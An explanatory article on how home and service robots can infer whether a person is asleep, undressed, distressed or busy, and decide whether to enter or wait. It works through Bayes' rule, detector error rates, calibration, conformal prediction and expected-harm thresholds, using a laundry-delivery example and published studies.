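# How robots should act when they are unsure whether a person is asleep, undressed, distressed or busy

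## What a social state is and why a robot can only infer it

Robots in homes, hospitals and offices often have to act before they know for sure what state the people around them are in. Suppose a robot carries folded laundry to a bedroom and finds the door half open. Its camera shows the foot of a bed and part of a person. The robot can enter and leave the laundry on a chair, wait in the corridor, or knock. If the person is awake, dressed and reading, entering is fine, and waiting outside for half an hour would be a nuisance. If the person is asleep, a knock may wake them where a quiet delivery would not. If they are undressed, knocking is best because it gives them time to cover up or call out, and entering quietly is the worst option. Someone who is crying may want company or may want the door shut. Someone on a call cannot easily answer a knock but might not mind a silent delivery.

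A social state is a condition of a person, such as being asleep, undressed, distressed or busy, that changes which actions towards them are appropriate. Whether a condition counts depends partly on what the robot can do. If a robot only vacuums the hallway, it matters whether someone nearby is asleep, because the robot makes noise, but it hardly matters whether they are dressed. To keep the arithmetic simple, one can group the bedroom cases into two classes, free and not to be disturbed. However, this puts the sleeper and the undressed person in the same class, even though a knock is appropriate for the undressed person and could wake the sleeper.

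Roboticists have used the term for more than a decade. Petrick and Foster (2013), in *Planning for Social Interaction in a Robot Bartender Domain*, described a two-armed robot that served drinks and used cameras and microphones to infer the "social states" of its customers, such as seeking attention. An earlier study of human bar customers had found that people who want service stand close to the bar and turn to look at the bartender, so the robot's software classed a customer as seeking attention if they were less than 30 centimetres from the bar and their torso pointed within 10 degrees of straight ahead. This rule tests only where the customer's body is and which way it faces, so a customer who leans on the bar while waiting for a friend satisfies it without wanting to be served.

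"Social context" is a broader and looser term than "social state". In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) searched 27,843 robotics articles from 2012 to 2023 and found 58 that used the phrase prominently, only four of which defined it. One definition included the physical setting, the participants' roles and their relative status; another included only the positions and velocities of the other agents. Across the four definitions, Thompson et al. identified three kinds of ingredient: features of the environment, attributes of individual agents, and relations between agents. A social state is an attribute of one person at one time. The context includes the facts that the room is a bedroom, that it is three in the afternoon and that the person inside is a guest. Such facts affect both how likely a state is and what a robot should do about it.

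### Activities, intentions, preferences and norms

A social state is easy to confuse with an activity, an intention, a standing preference or a norm. An activity is what a person's body is doing, such as lying down, typing or talking. An intention is what the person means to do, such as getting up in ten minutes or finishing a call before lunch. A standing preference holds across many occasions, so a person can have the preference "never wake me" even while wide awake. A norm is a rule that people in a place generally expect one another to follow, such as "knock first".

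The distinctions matter because each item enters a decision at a different point. A robot can't apply "Never wake me" until it has some estimate of whether the person is asleep. It can follow "Knock first" without any estimate, but it will then knock even if the person is asleep. Instructions also depend on what the speaker takes for granted. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a framework for detecting and repairing failures between people and robots, represents this in three parts: the goal, the physical situation and the norms in force. Someone who says "take this up to the bedroom" may assume the room is empty, in which case the instruction doesn't account for the condition of anybody else who is on the bed.

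An activity is usually the easiest of these things to detect, but it is a poor guide to the person's state. A person lying on a bed with closed eyes may be asleep, resting, ill or listening to music. A person at a desk with their head in their hands may be in despair or concentrating. Someone whose bare shoulders show above a duvet may be undressed or wearing a strapless top. The setting helps to narrow the possibilities. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2014) gives the example of a scream, which means something different from a person alone at home than it does at a sports event. But the setting seldom leaves only one possibility, and knowing that a person is in a bedroom in the afternoon rules out few of them.

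A person can be in several states at once. People sleep undressed in hot weather, and people cry on the telephone. A combination can call for a response that neither state would suggest alone. Distress may be a reason to go in, for example, but a distressed person may also want to be left alone. (Wanting to be left alone just now is a social state, while "Leave me alone whenever I cry" is a standing preference.) Software that gives each person a single label cannot represent such a case. If four conditions can each be present or absent, there are sixteen combinations to distinguish, and mistakes do the most harm in some of the rare ones.

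### Hidden states, readings and beliefs

A hidden state is one that a robot cannot observe directly and has to infer from sensor data. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) formally divides a situation into the states of the world, the human and the robot. The robot has no direct access to the human's state, only observations that may be noisy or incomplete. The human state in that work is something like position or orientation, which a better, well-placed camera could measure. Sleep, distress and busyness are harder to determine because even a perfect picture shows only their usual signs, such as closed eyes, wet cheeks or a headset. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) likewise treats emotion as something a robot cannot measure and has to infer from body position, joint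 angles and how fast the joints turn. A clear view would show whether a person is undressed, but getting that view would itself harm the person.

A reading is what the robot's sensors and models produce as an estimate of a person's state, such as "asleep" on its internal display, and it can differ from the person's actual state. Readings can also come from sources beyond the robot's own camera. *WSM-Aware HRI* adds connected devices and outside services as another source of evidence for conditions that the robot cannot establish on the spot. In the laundry example, a shared calendar or a bedroom light switch could provide this evidence. These readings can be wrong too, because people forget to cancel meetings and fall asleep with the light on.

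A robot's belief, in the technical sense, is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states after taking its sensor readings into account. These probabilities add up to one. The robot bartender shows why it is useful to keep the whole set. Its first version stored only the most likely interpretation of its sensor data. Foster and Petrick (2014), in *Planning for Social Interaction with Sensor Uncertainty*, extended it to store the alternatives with their confidence scores, so that one customer's order appeared as green lemonade with a score of 0.677 and blue lemonade with 0.322. The first version would have recorded only "green lemonade", just as it would have with a score of 0.99. At a bar, a mistake could mean one wrong drink, but outside a bedroom, the difference between 99% and 68% confidence that the person is free may decide whether the robot should go in.

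Foster and Petrick's example also lists a second customer as not seeking attention, with a confidence score of 0.45. If that score were a probability, the customer would be more likely to be seeking attention, at 0.55. A model's confidence score is therefore not necessarily a probability, and a robot cannot simply copy it into its belief.

Before any reading arrives, the robot can still start from the base rate, which is how often a state occurs in a given place and time. Most people in bedrooms at three in the morning are asleep; at three in the afternoon few are. The same reading, "awake", should therefore leave the robot much less sure at night. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the exact relation:

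P(state | reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) ÷ P(reading)

Here P(state) is the base rate, P(reading | state) is how often people in that state produce the reading, and P(reading) is how often the reading occurs across all states. When a second reading comes in, the result of the first calculation replaces the base rate. This works directly only if the readings err independently. Two photographs taken a second apart through the same gap in the door are nearly the same evidence, and a robot that treats them as independent will become too sure.

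The formula also makes it risky to set a probability to zero carelessly, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. In one worked example from the *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework*, two emotional variables yield nine possible combinations, and a single observation reduces the probability of six of them to zero. No later reading could bring those six back unless the model also allows for people to change. Without that allowance, a laundry robot that ruled out "asleep" because the radio was on would keep ruling it out however still the person lay.

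A robot makes a miss when it fails to detect a state that is present, and a false alarm when it reports one that is absent. Which error is which depends on the state the robot is trying to detect. In the laundry example, that state is "not to be disturbed", so a miss sends the robot in while the person is asleep, and a false alarm keeps it in the corridor when the person would have welcomed clean shirts. Adjusting a given detector to report "not to be disturbed" more readily reduces misses but adds false alarms.

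The miss rate is a share of the occasions when the person should not be disturbed, and the false alarm rate is a share of the occasions when the person is free. A robot at the door needs to know how often a reading of "free" is correct, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, meaning how often the person is free at that place and time. A "free" reading from the same detector can therefore deserve trust in an office at noon but very little in a bedroom at dawn.

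### Uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness

A robot can be unsure in several ways, and probabilities suit only one of them. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) criticize roboticists for using these three words interchangeably and propose distinguishing them. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a user asks for the toy car under the table and the robot can't see whether it is there. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, such as "pick up the apple" when several apples are on the table. A concept is vague if it has no sharp boundary, such as "thoroughly" in "clean this table thoroughly".

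Their examples are all instructions, but the distinctions also apply to a person's condition. Dozing aside, the woman behind the door is either asleep or not, and the robot is uncertain which. Ambiguity arises when people speak. "Not now" from inside the room might mean that the robot should wait outside or that it should come back tomorrow. "Busy" is vague. A surgeon in mid-operation is busy and a man staring out of a train window is not, but a woman scrolling through her phone while the kettle boils is not clearly either, and a better camera would not help. If an observer who knew every fact would still hesitate, the problem lies in the word. The request "Don't come in if I'm busy" contains all three problems, since it leaves open whether reaching an arm round the door counts as coming in, how busy the person has to be, and whether they are on a call at this moment.

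Uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness have different remedies. Sun and colleagues say that a robot which cannot see the toy car should move to get a better view. The natural remedy for an ambiguous phrase is to find out which meaning the speaker intended. Neither remedy resolves vagueness, so someone has to define the term, for instance by counting a person as busy if they are on a call or have typed within the last minute. A robot's "70% busy" has a definite meaning only after someone has defined "busy", and two designers who define it differently can get different numbers from the same video. The three problems overlap somewhat. Sun and colleagues treat vagueness that comes from missing information as a form of uncertainty, and they class speech lost in background noise under both ambiguity and uncertainty.

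### Misreading the state and choosing badly

A robot that wakes a sleeping person may have wrongly inferred that the person was awake, or it may have correctly inferred that they were asleep and made the bad choice to knock anyway. The person cannot tell which error occurred, but the two need different fixes, because better sensing fixes only the first.

Existing classifications of robot failure make distinctions similar to the one between misreading a person and choosing badly, but they don't match it exactly. *REX* (2024), a work on how robots should repair and explain their failures, reviews several of these classifications. One, by Tian and Oviatt, divides a robot's social errors into five groups, including errors in understanding the user and errors of social skill. Those two groups roughly correspond to misreading and choosing badly.

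The main subject here is what a robot should do when it cannot fully trust its readings. Misreading still matters because it limits how well any choice can turn out. If a detector's readings were pure noise, the robot could do no better than act on the base rate and treat every afternoon alike. Accurate sensing is not enough without judgement, since a robot could identify every sleeper correctly and still vacuum beside the bed. A bad outcome does not prove that the robot's sensing or judgement was at fault. Even when a robot has good grounds for thinking a person is free, and its belief reflects those grounds, it will sometimes walk in on someone who is not.

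### Where such robots work in late 2026

For now, a person often does part of the judging. A 2026 assessment of robot capabilities by the research group Epoch AI found that autonomous navigation was in commercial use for food delivery, warehouse transport and inspection, but that most household tasks had not reached that stage. Paid cleaning by humanoid robots has nevertheless begun. The San Francisco company Gatsby launched a service in May 2026 at $150 per apartment, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. Tau Robotics followed in the same city in July with a pilot at $30 an hour, open to 1,000 households, and had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes how Tau's technicians wear virtual-reality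 goggles to look through the robot's cameras remotely, tell it where to vacuum and step in when it gets stuck. When one of these robots comes to a half-open bedroom door, the decision to go in may therefore fall to a stranger in a headset, which is its own privacy problem. Tau's chief executive expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

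## How often machines misread people and what their confidence is worth

To see how far the robot in the laundry example can trust a reading, suppose that the person in the bedroom should not be disturbed on 20% of its visits. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 visits, the person should not be disturbed on 200, and the detector catches 180 of these and misses 20. The person is free on the other 800, and the detector reads 720 of these correctly and raises a false alarm on 80.

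The robot therefore receives a "free" reading on 740 visits, and on 20 of them it would disturb someone by going in, which is a chance of 2.7%. It receives a "do not disturb" reading on 260 visits, and 180 of those readings are right, or 69%. Bayes' rule gives the first figure directly:

P(not to be disturbed | "free") = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.027

Both error rates are 10%, yet one reading is almost always right and the other is wrong about three times in ten. This is because free visits outnumber the others four to one and so produce a lot of false alarms. At other base rates, the same detector gives these figures:

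| Base rate of "not to be disturbed" | Chance of disturbing someone after a "free" reading | Chance that a "do not disturb" reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 99% |

In a bedroom at dawn, where the last row might apply, a "free" reading is no more likely to be right than wrong. The miss rate matters just as much. If the detector misses 30% of cases in an unfamiliar house instead of 10%, the 2.7% in the second row rises to 7.7%.

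Few published results come in a form that fits this calculation. Many researchers report accuracy, the share of all readings that are right. The laundry detector's accuracy is 90%, but a broken detector that reported "free" on every visit would still score 80%. Others report the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of positive reports that are right, here 180 of 260, or 69%. Recall is the share of actual cases that the detector catches, here 90%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

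F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The laundry detector's F1 is 0.78. The broken detector catches nobody and scores zero, so F1 is harder to inflate than accuracy. But F1 still combines misses and false alarms into one number, and the difference between them matters when a robot is deciding whether to walk in. A detector with an F1 of 0.78 might miss nobody and raise many false alarms, or raise no false alarms and miss 36% of cases.

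### Activities in real homes

The laundry detector's 10% error rates are an assumption, and results from real homes suggest it is fairly generous. Toyota Smarthome, a widely used test, contains about 16,000 video clips of older people going about their day without instructions on how to do anything. A model has to decide which of 31 activities each clip shows. In *Compact Recurrent Transformer with Persistent Memory*, Mucllari, Daniels and colleagues (2025) reached a mean class accuracy of 73.4%, the highest among the models they compared. This means that, averaged over the activities, their model mislabelled about 27% of each activity's clips. The figure doesn't show how often the model reported a given activity when it was absent.

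Each of those clips has a single activity to identify, but a robot at a bedroom door gets a continuous stream with no marks showing where one activity ends and the next begins. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on continuous records from motion detectors, door contacts and similar sensors in four homes. After every sensor event, each method had to identify the current activity from the last 100 events. The best method, which the paper introduced, had macro-F1 scores (F1 computed for each activity and then averaged) of 40%, 45% and 49% in three of the homes and 73% in the fourth. In two of the homes, fewer than half of the 100-event windows contained only one activity. When someone has just stopped tidying and lain down, which is a time when a robot might well bring in the laundry, most of the recent evidence still points to tidying.

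Vision-language models do better on some tests, but the tests vary widely. The *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for five home activities, including reading, watching television and exercising. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 82% and 96%, and Xiaomi's own small model, trained for homes, scored between 90% and 99%. Xiaomi ran the test internally and gathered its home footage from volunteers it had trained to perform the activities according to set rules. Scores may be lower for people who are not performing for a camera, since they read with the book half hidden and fall asleep in front of the television.

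*OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about footage that owners of Wyze home cameras had shared online. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, answered 81.2% correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. Every model ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed and on shrunken video frames, so the same models might do better with more reasoning time and sharper pictures. However, the result provides little evidence about bedrooms, because only 8% of the questions concern indoor scenes and more than half involve animals.

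The comparison of model types may matter more for a household robot. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) trailed the best closed one by 16 percentage points on questions about what was visible in a clip. The gap was 37 points on questions about what a person or animal intended, what showed that intention, and how the homeowner should respond. A family that wants to keep bedroom footage off a company's servers would need a model that runs in the house, which for now may mean accepting more of the misreadings a social robot has to avoid.

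A model's error rate can change with the wording of its prompt. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) describes a test in which the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to identify the activities in 640 videos of rehabilitation exercises. It got 53.4% right with a prompt based on an existing description of the activities and substantially more with an optimized prompt. The optimized prompt did not produce the same gain in larger models of the same family. Designers therefore have to measure the errors again when they switch to a newer model or reword the instructions.

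Detectors also encounter activities that were missing from their training. *PovNet+* (2026) reports trials in which an assistive robot named Leia had to recognize familiar daily activities and flag unfamiliar ones as new. It succeeded 80% of the time at each. When it failed to flag an unfamiliar activity, the robot labeled it as a familiar one with a shared feature. For example, it sometimes labeled flossing as brushing teeth because both involve a hand moving near the mouth. A robot in a bedroom could similarly label an activity its designers hadn't anticipated as "reading".

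Not all of these errors would matter at the door. A model that confuses reading with watching television is wrong in a 31-way test, but the laundry robot may treat both as "free". Tests with many activities can therefore overstate the errors in a two-way decision. They can also understate how serious they are, because the averages give a common, harmless confusion the same weight as confusing a sleeping person with a waking one.

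### Sleep and quiet wakefulness

Stillness alone does not show that someone is asleep, because people who are awake lie still too. For *Estimating Human Interruptibility in the Home for Remote Communication* (2006), Takemae, Ohno and colleagues put a ceiling camera and a microphone in the living room of a Japanese family for five days. Every 15 minutes, timers worn by the mother and her adult daughter buzzed, and whoever was in the room recorded what she was doing and how irritating an interruption would be. All 16 reports of sleep came with the highest level of irritation. Nothing else they describe was so consistent, so it is especially important that a robot recognize sleep correctly.

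Their software estimated irritation from sound and movement, and its estimates correlated at only 0.51 with what the women reported. One of the main causes of error was that sleeping and watching television produced very similar body motion. Another was that the software gave a single estimate for the whole room, which failed when one person was asleep and another was writing. The study covered only two people and 127 reports, and a modern camera could detect closed eyes if it had a clear view of the face. But a robot looking through a half-open door at someone facing the wall in the dark would still have to judge by movement.

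Judging sleep by movement tends to produce lopsided errors. Wrist-worn sleep trackers, which rely heavily on lack of movement, miss very little sleep but raise many false alarms, because they count much of the time that people lie awake and still as sleep. A robot that used such a tracker would seldom walk in on a sleeper but would often wait outside the room of someone quietly reading. High overall accuracy can hide this problem, because people spend most of the night asleep and the tracker gets nearly all of those hours right.

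### Busyness in offices and workshops

Researchers have measured busyness for longer, mostly as interruptibility, or how acceptable it is to interrupt someone at a given moment. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) reported on 602 hours of audio and video from the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrators to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5. They gave the least interruptible rating, or were too occupied to answer, on 32% of the 672 occasions when they were present.

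The researchers then showed 40 people 15- or 30-second clips from just before these ratings and asked them to judge how interruptible the administrator was. The judges distinguished "highly non-interruptible" moments from the rest 76.9% of the time. Always answering "not highly non-interruptible" would have been correct about 70% of the time. On the full five-point scale, the judges rated the administrator as more interruptible than the administrator had reported in 50.5% of cases and as less interruptible in 18.7%. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that self-interest may have played a part, since the judges were asked to imagine that they wanted to interrupt. If so, a robot trained on the guesses of people who want something from the occupant could learn the same bias and miss moments when the occupant should not be interrupted.

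A statistical model using sensor data reached 82.4% accuracy, significantly better than the judges' 76.9%. But most of the sensor data was simulated by people who watched the recordings and noted whether anyone was talking, whether the telephone was in use and so on. The most useful single fact was whether anyone was talking, which gave 75.9% accuracy by itself. When the researchers replaced the human notes on talking with a real microphone and a program that detected silence, accuracy was 76.9%, the same as the judges'.

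The 82.4% accuracy also leaves the miss rate largely unknown. The model made about 118 errors in 672 cases. It would have overlooked 55% of the moments when the administrator was highly non-interruptible if all the errors had been misses, and none if all had been false alarms.

Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, had a mobile robot judge whether people were interruptible using only its own sensors. Their earlier model had scored almost perfectly on a fixed set of kitchen images. In pilot studies in a mock workshop, the same model's F1 score was only 0.79, though the kitchen scores used a different measure. Its output also often flickered between "interruptible" and "not interruptible" while the scene barely changed. They blamed the much greater variety of poses and tasks in the workshop. The kitchen results had also depended on labels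 that people had attached to objects by hand, which a working robot cannot count on.

The researchers redesigned the system to recognize objects for itself and track the angles of a person's joints, and trained it on data from the new setting. F1 rose to 0.87. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other places. The system could recognize the tablet that displayed the participants' building instructions. Because the experimenters took it away during breaks, seeing it on the table was a good sign that the person was busy, but a bedroom has no equivalent.

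In the main study, 42 participants alternated between building wooden structures and resting, while the robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with a task of its own. In one group the robot interrupted after a random wait, in another when its model indicated that the person was interruptible, and in a third when a hidden human operator gave the signal.

| | Random timing | Model | Human operator |
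|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait when the person was building | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait when the person was resting | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Share of interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median rating of the robot's consideration and timing | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Participants in all three groups got about the same amount done, partly because they ignored the robot when it came at a bad time. They clearly preferred the robot with the model to the one with random timing. Still, almost a third of the model's interruptions came while the person was building, which seems high for a classifier with an F1 of 0.87. One likely reason is that the robot kept checking. It approached after 2.5 seconds of unbroken "interruptible" readings, and a person who builds for several minutes gives the classifier many chances to produce such a run by mistake. A robot that waits at a door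 until it gets an "interruptible" reading has the same problem, and its error rate per visit can be much higher than its error rate per reading.

The human operators did better but sometimes disagreed. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes came in as the participant was finishing. They had the same instructions and training, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the vagueness of "busy".

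*Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018) uses a scale with four levels of interruptibility. A separate "unknown" level covers cases where the robot has detected a person but can't judge their state, for example because they are too far away. The robot can then move for a better view or approach someone else. To use the "unknown" level properly, it needs some indication of when its own reading is poor.

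### Calibration and selective prediction

Confidence is the obvious candidate, but it can mislead. The most confident of Fogarty and colleagues' judges were no more accurate than the others. Machines can have the same fault, and researchers measure it as calibration error. They sort the readings into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of readings that were right, and average the gaps:

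calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of readings, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. A value of zero means stated confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

A calibration error of zero can hide large differences in how accurate a robot's readings are. Suppose the laundry robot attached a confidence of 90% to every reading. Its calibration error would be zero, because 900 of its 1,000 readings are right. Yet its "free" readings are right 97.3% of the time and its "do not disturb" readings only 69.2%. If the robot instead gave each reading the figure for its type, its calibration error would still be zero, but its confidence would be far more useful.

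Selective prediction captures the difference. The robot acts on a reading only if the confidence is at least some cut-off τ, and otherwise holds back. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(τ) = readings with confidence of at least τ ÷ all readings

selective accuracy(τ) = correct readings with confidence of at least τ ÷ readings with confidence of at least τ

With a cut-off of 95%, the robot that always states 90% never acts. The other acts on all its "free" readings, which gives a coverage of 74% and a selective accuracy of 97.3%. (Where to put the cut-off depends on the harm of each mistake, which is a separate question.)

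*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, March 2026) examined both properties in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by now dated vision-language model. The researchers showed the model first-person kitchen videos from two collections, EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-KITCHENS-100, and asked what the person would do next. For each clip, the model produced a ranked list of ten guesses five times, with some randomness, so that the researchers could see how much its answers varied.

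They compared four ways of getting a confidence figure. The simplest took the model's stated confidence from a single run. "Consistency" counted how many of the five runs agreed on each position in the list. A weighted version counted runs more heavily when the model's stated confidence was higher. "Pairwise ranking" compared how the model ordered pairs of guesses across the five runs and turned these comparisons into probabilities.

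| Method | First guess right, EGTEA | Calibration error, EGTEA | First guess right, EPIC | Calibration error, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 16.0% | 0.24 | 2.6% | 0.25 |
| Consistency | 16.2% | 0.60 | 3.0% | 0.60 |
| Weighted consistency | 16.2% | 0.62 | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| Pairwise ranking | 15.1% | 0.70 | 2.6% | 0.64 |

Guessing someone's next action before it starts is hard, so the low accuracy is not surprising. The calibration errors are more worrying. If pairwise ranking was overconfident in every bin, its calibration error of 0.70 on EGTEA means that its confidence averaged about 85%, while only 15% of its guesses were right. Agreement between runs was not a reliable sign of a correct guess either, because a model can make the same mistake in all five runs.

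Pairwise ranking was nevertheless the best at separating good guesses from bad ones, although its confidence figures were the least believable. As the researchers raised the cut-off, it kept a higher selective accuracy than the other methods and its coverage dropped more steeply. Designers can often correct the confidence figures if they have enough labelled examples from the place where the robot will work. They can record how often guesses at each confidence level were right and use that figure instead of the stated one, which need not change the order of the guesses. This correction can't separate good guesses from bad ones if a method gives both the same confidence.

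Du and colleagues also measured calibration for the whole list of ten guesses by comparing the average confidence in the list with how often the list contained the right action. Pairwise ranking had an error of only 0.027 on EPIC, but 0.387 on EGTEA. The low error on EPIC looks like a coincidence, because the method's probabilities add up to one over all the candidates, so the average of ten of them can never exceed 10%. The list contained the right action 12.4% of the time on EPIC and 48.7% of the time on EGTEA. A method can therefore have a low calibration error even if its confidence reflects nothing about the particular clip.

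The study is limited because it used a single model and no robot acted on the predictions. A stronger model would score better, but a designer would still have to check both calibration and separation, since a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

### Prediction sets and asking for help

There is a way to get a guarantee even from badly calibrated confidence. In conformal prediction, the system outputs a set of answers instead of a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to robots that use a large language model to plan. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should notice that it doesn't know which to take. Their method, called KnowNo, works as follows:

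1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter serves as that option's score.
3. Beforehand, people have labelled the right option in a few hundred sample situations, the calibration set. For each one, the researchers compute 1 minus the score that the right option received. A high value means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
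4. They sort these values and find a cut-off q that most of them do not exceed. With N situations and a tolerated failure rate of ε, q is the value at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, it carries it out. If there are more, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 400 sample situations and the tolerated failure rate is 15%. Then q is the 341st value from the bottom. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.2. The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 samples, its own value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 401. The chance that it does not exceed the 341st of the samples is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. This argument makes no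 use of the quality of the scores. (Ren and colleagues also make a small adjustment to allow for an unlucky sample.)

Poor scores still make the robot ask for help more often. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot settled on a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it would have been correct 62% of the time. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters regardless of what they stood for, the planner still met the target but needed help in 86% of trials. A robot could satisfy the guarantee by asking every time, but if it asks the person behind the bedroom door, it would disturb them on every visit.

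The guarantee also does not cover the whole task. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, since an arm can drop things even when the plan is right. More importantly for social states, Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly. If a camera system has described a sleeping person as awake, even a careful planner will be planning for the wrong situation. They also assume that the person answers truthfully and that new situations resemble the calibration set. Banerjee and colleagues' move from the kitchen images to the workshop, for example, would break this last assumption.

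Ren and colleagues named uncertainty in perception as the next thing to include. Researchers have since extended set-based methods from plans to people. In 2024 work by Lidard and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, a robot predicts a set of possible human intentions rather than one. But Du and colleagues observe that methods for planning under uncertainty typically assume that perception supplies reliable estimates, and their own results give reason to doubt that assumption.

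### Average coverage and rare states

A further weakness would remain even if perception were perfectly included. The guarantee is an average over all situations, and an average can hide a rare state. Suppose the laundry robot uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible states for the person, with 95% coverage, so that on 950 of 1,000 visits the set contains the person's true state. Suppose also that the person is undressed on 2% of visits, or 20 in 1,000. The robot could leave "undressed" out of the set on 15 of those 20 visits and still meet its target, as long as it made no more than 35 errors on the other 980:

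(0.02 × 25%) + (0.98 × 96.4%) = 95%

The guarantee holds even though the robot fails in 15 of the 20 cases that matter most, and it would still hold if the robot failed in all 20. Whenever a state is rarer than the tolerated failure rate, the guarantee alone does not limit how often the robot fails in that state.

This can happen in practice because the cut-off q comes from the whole calibration set, which consists mostly of common states. A set of 400 visits would include about eight with an undressed person. If the model tends to give "undressed" a low score because it was trained on few examples, those eight cases will barely change the cut-off, and the robot will keep leaving that state out.

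The standard remedy is to calibrate each state separately, computing its cut-off only from cases of that state. The 95% then applies to visits with an undressed person as well as to visits overall. This takes at least 19 labelled cases of each state, because with fewer the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list. If the person is undressed on 2% of visits, the robot would need about 950 visits to collect 19 cases, and somebody would have to record and label people undressing, which is itself a harm. The lower cut-off would also put "undressed" in the set on many visits when the person is fully dressed, so the robot would spend more time waiting or knocking.

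## Choosing when the two possible mistakes do unequal harm

In the laundry example, a robot that goes in after a "free" reading has a 2.7% chance of disturbing someone. Whether that is low enough depends on how much worse it is to disturb someone than to deliver the laundry late.

Let p be the probability that the person should not be disturbed, D the harm of disturbing them and W the harm of waiting needlessly. To keep things simple, assume that the right choice does no harm:

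| | Not to be disturbed (probability p) | Free (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | D | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | W |

The expected harm of an action is its harm in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, added up:

expected harm of entering = p × D

expected harm of waiting = (1 − p) × W

The robot should take the action with the lower expected harm, so it should enter when p × D < (1 − p) × W. Adding p × W to both sides gives p × (W + D) < W, and therefore:

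enter only if p < W ÷ (W + D)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose disturbing someone is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly, so that W = 1 and D = 50. The threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%, and the 2.7% chance of disturbing the person is above it. Entering has an expected harm of 1.35, and waiting has an expected harm of 0.97. The robot should therefore wait, even though its detector has just classified the person as free.

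This seems less odd if we count visits. If the robot went in after all 740 "free" readings, it would disturb someone 20 times, for a total harm of 1,000. If it stayed out after all of them, it would wait needlessly 720 times, for a total harm of 720. It should also wait after a "do not disturb" reading, so it waits on every visit and the detector makes no difference to what it does. A detector is useful for a decision only if some reading can move p across the threshold. Here a modest improvement would be enough. If the miss rate fell from 10% to below 7.2%, the robot should go in after a "free" reading.

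### How the threshold moves with the harm, the hour and the action

Entering and waiting are equally good when D ÷ W equals (1 − p) ÷ p. After a "free" reading in the afternoon, (1 − p) ÷ p is 720 ÷ 20, or 36. A household therefore only has to decide whether an intrusion is more or less than 36 times as bad as a late delivery. It doesn't have to choose between 50 and 80 times, because the robot should wait in either case.

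The break-even figure depends heavily on the base rate, and so on the time of day. The hours in this table are only illustrations, with W = 1 and D = 50 throughout:

| Visit and base rate of "not to be disturbed" | p after a "free" reading | Expected harm of entering | Expected harm of waiting | D at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late morning, 5% | 0.6% | 0.29 | 0.99 | 171 |
| Afternoon, 20% | 2.7% | 1.35 | 0.97 | 36 |
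| Late evening, 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Dawn, 90% | 50% | 25 | 0.50 | 1 |

With these harms, the robot should enter only in the late morning. The choice between entering and staying out changes at a base rate of about 15%. These results assume that the detector's error rates hold. If the detector misses 30% of cases in an unfamiliar house, the break-even D in the afternoon falls from 36 to 12.

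W can change too. If the resident needs a clean shirt for an interview, a late delivery might be five times as bad as usual, which raises the threshold to 5/55, or 9%, and makes entering the better choice at 2.7%. But someone waiting for a clean shirt is also more likely than usual to be undressed, so the base rate rises along with W, and adjusting only one of them will give the wrong answer.

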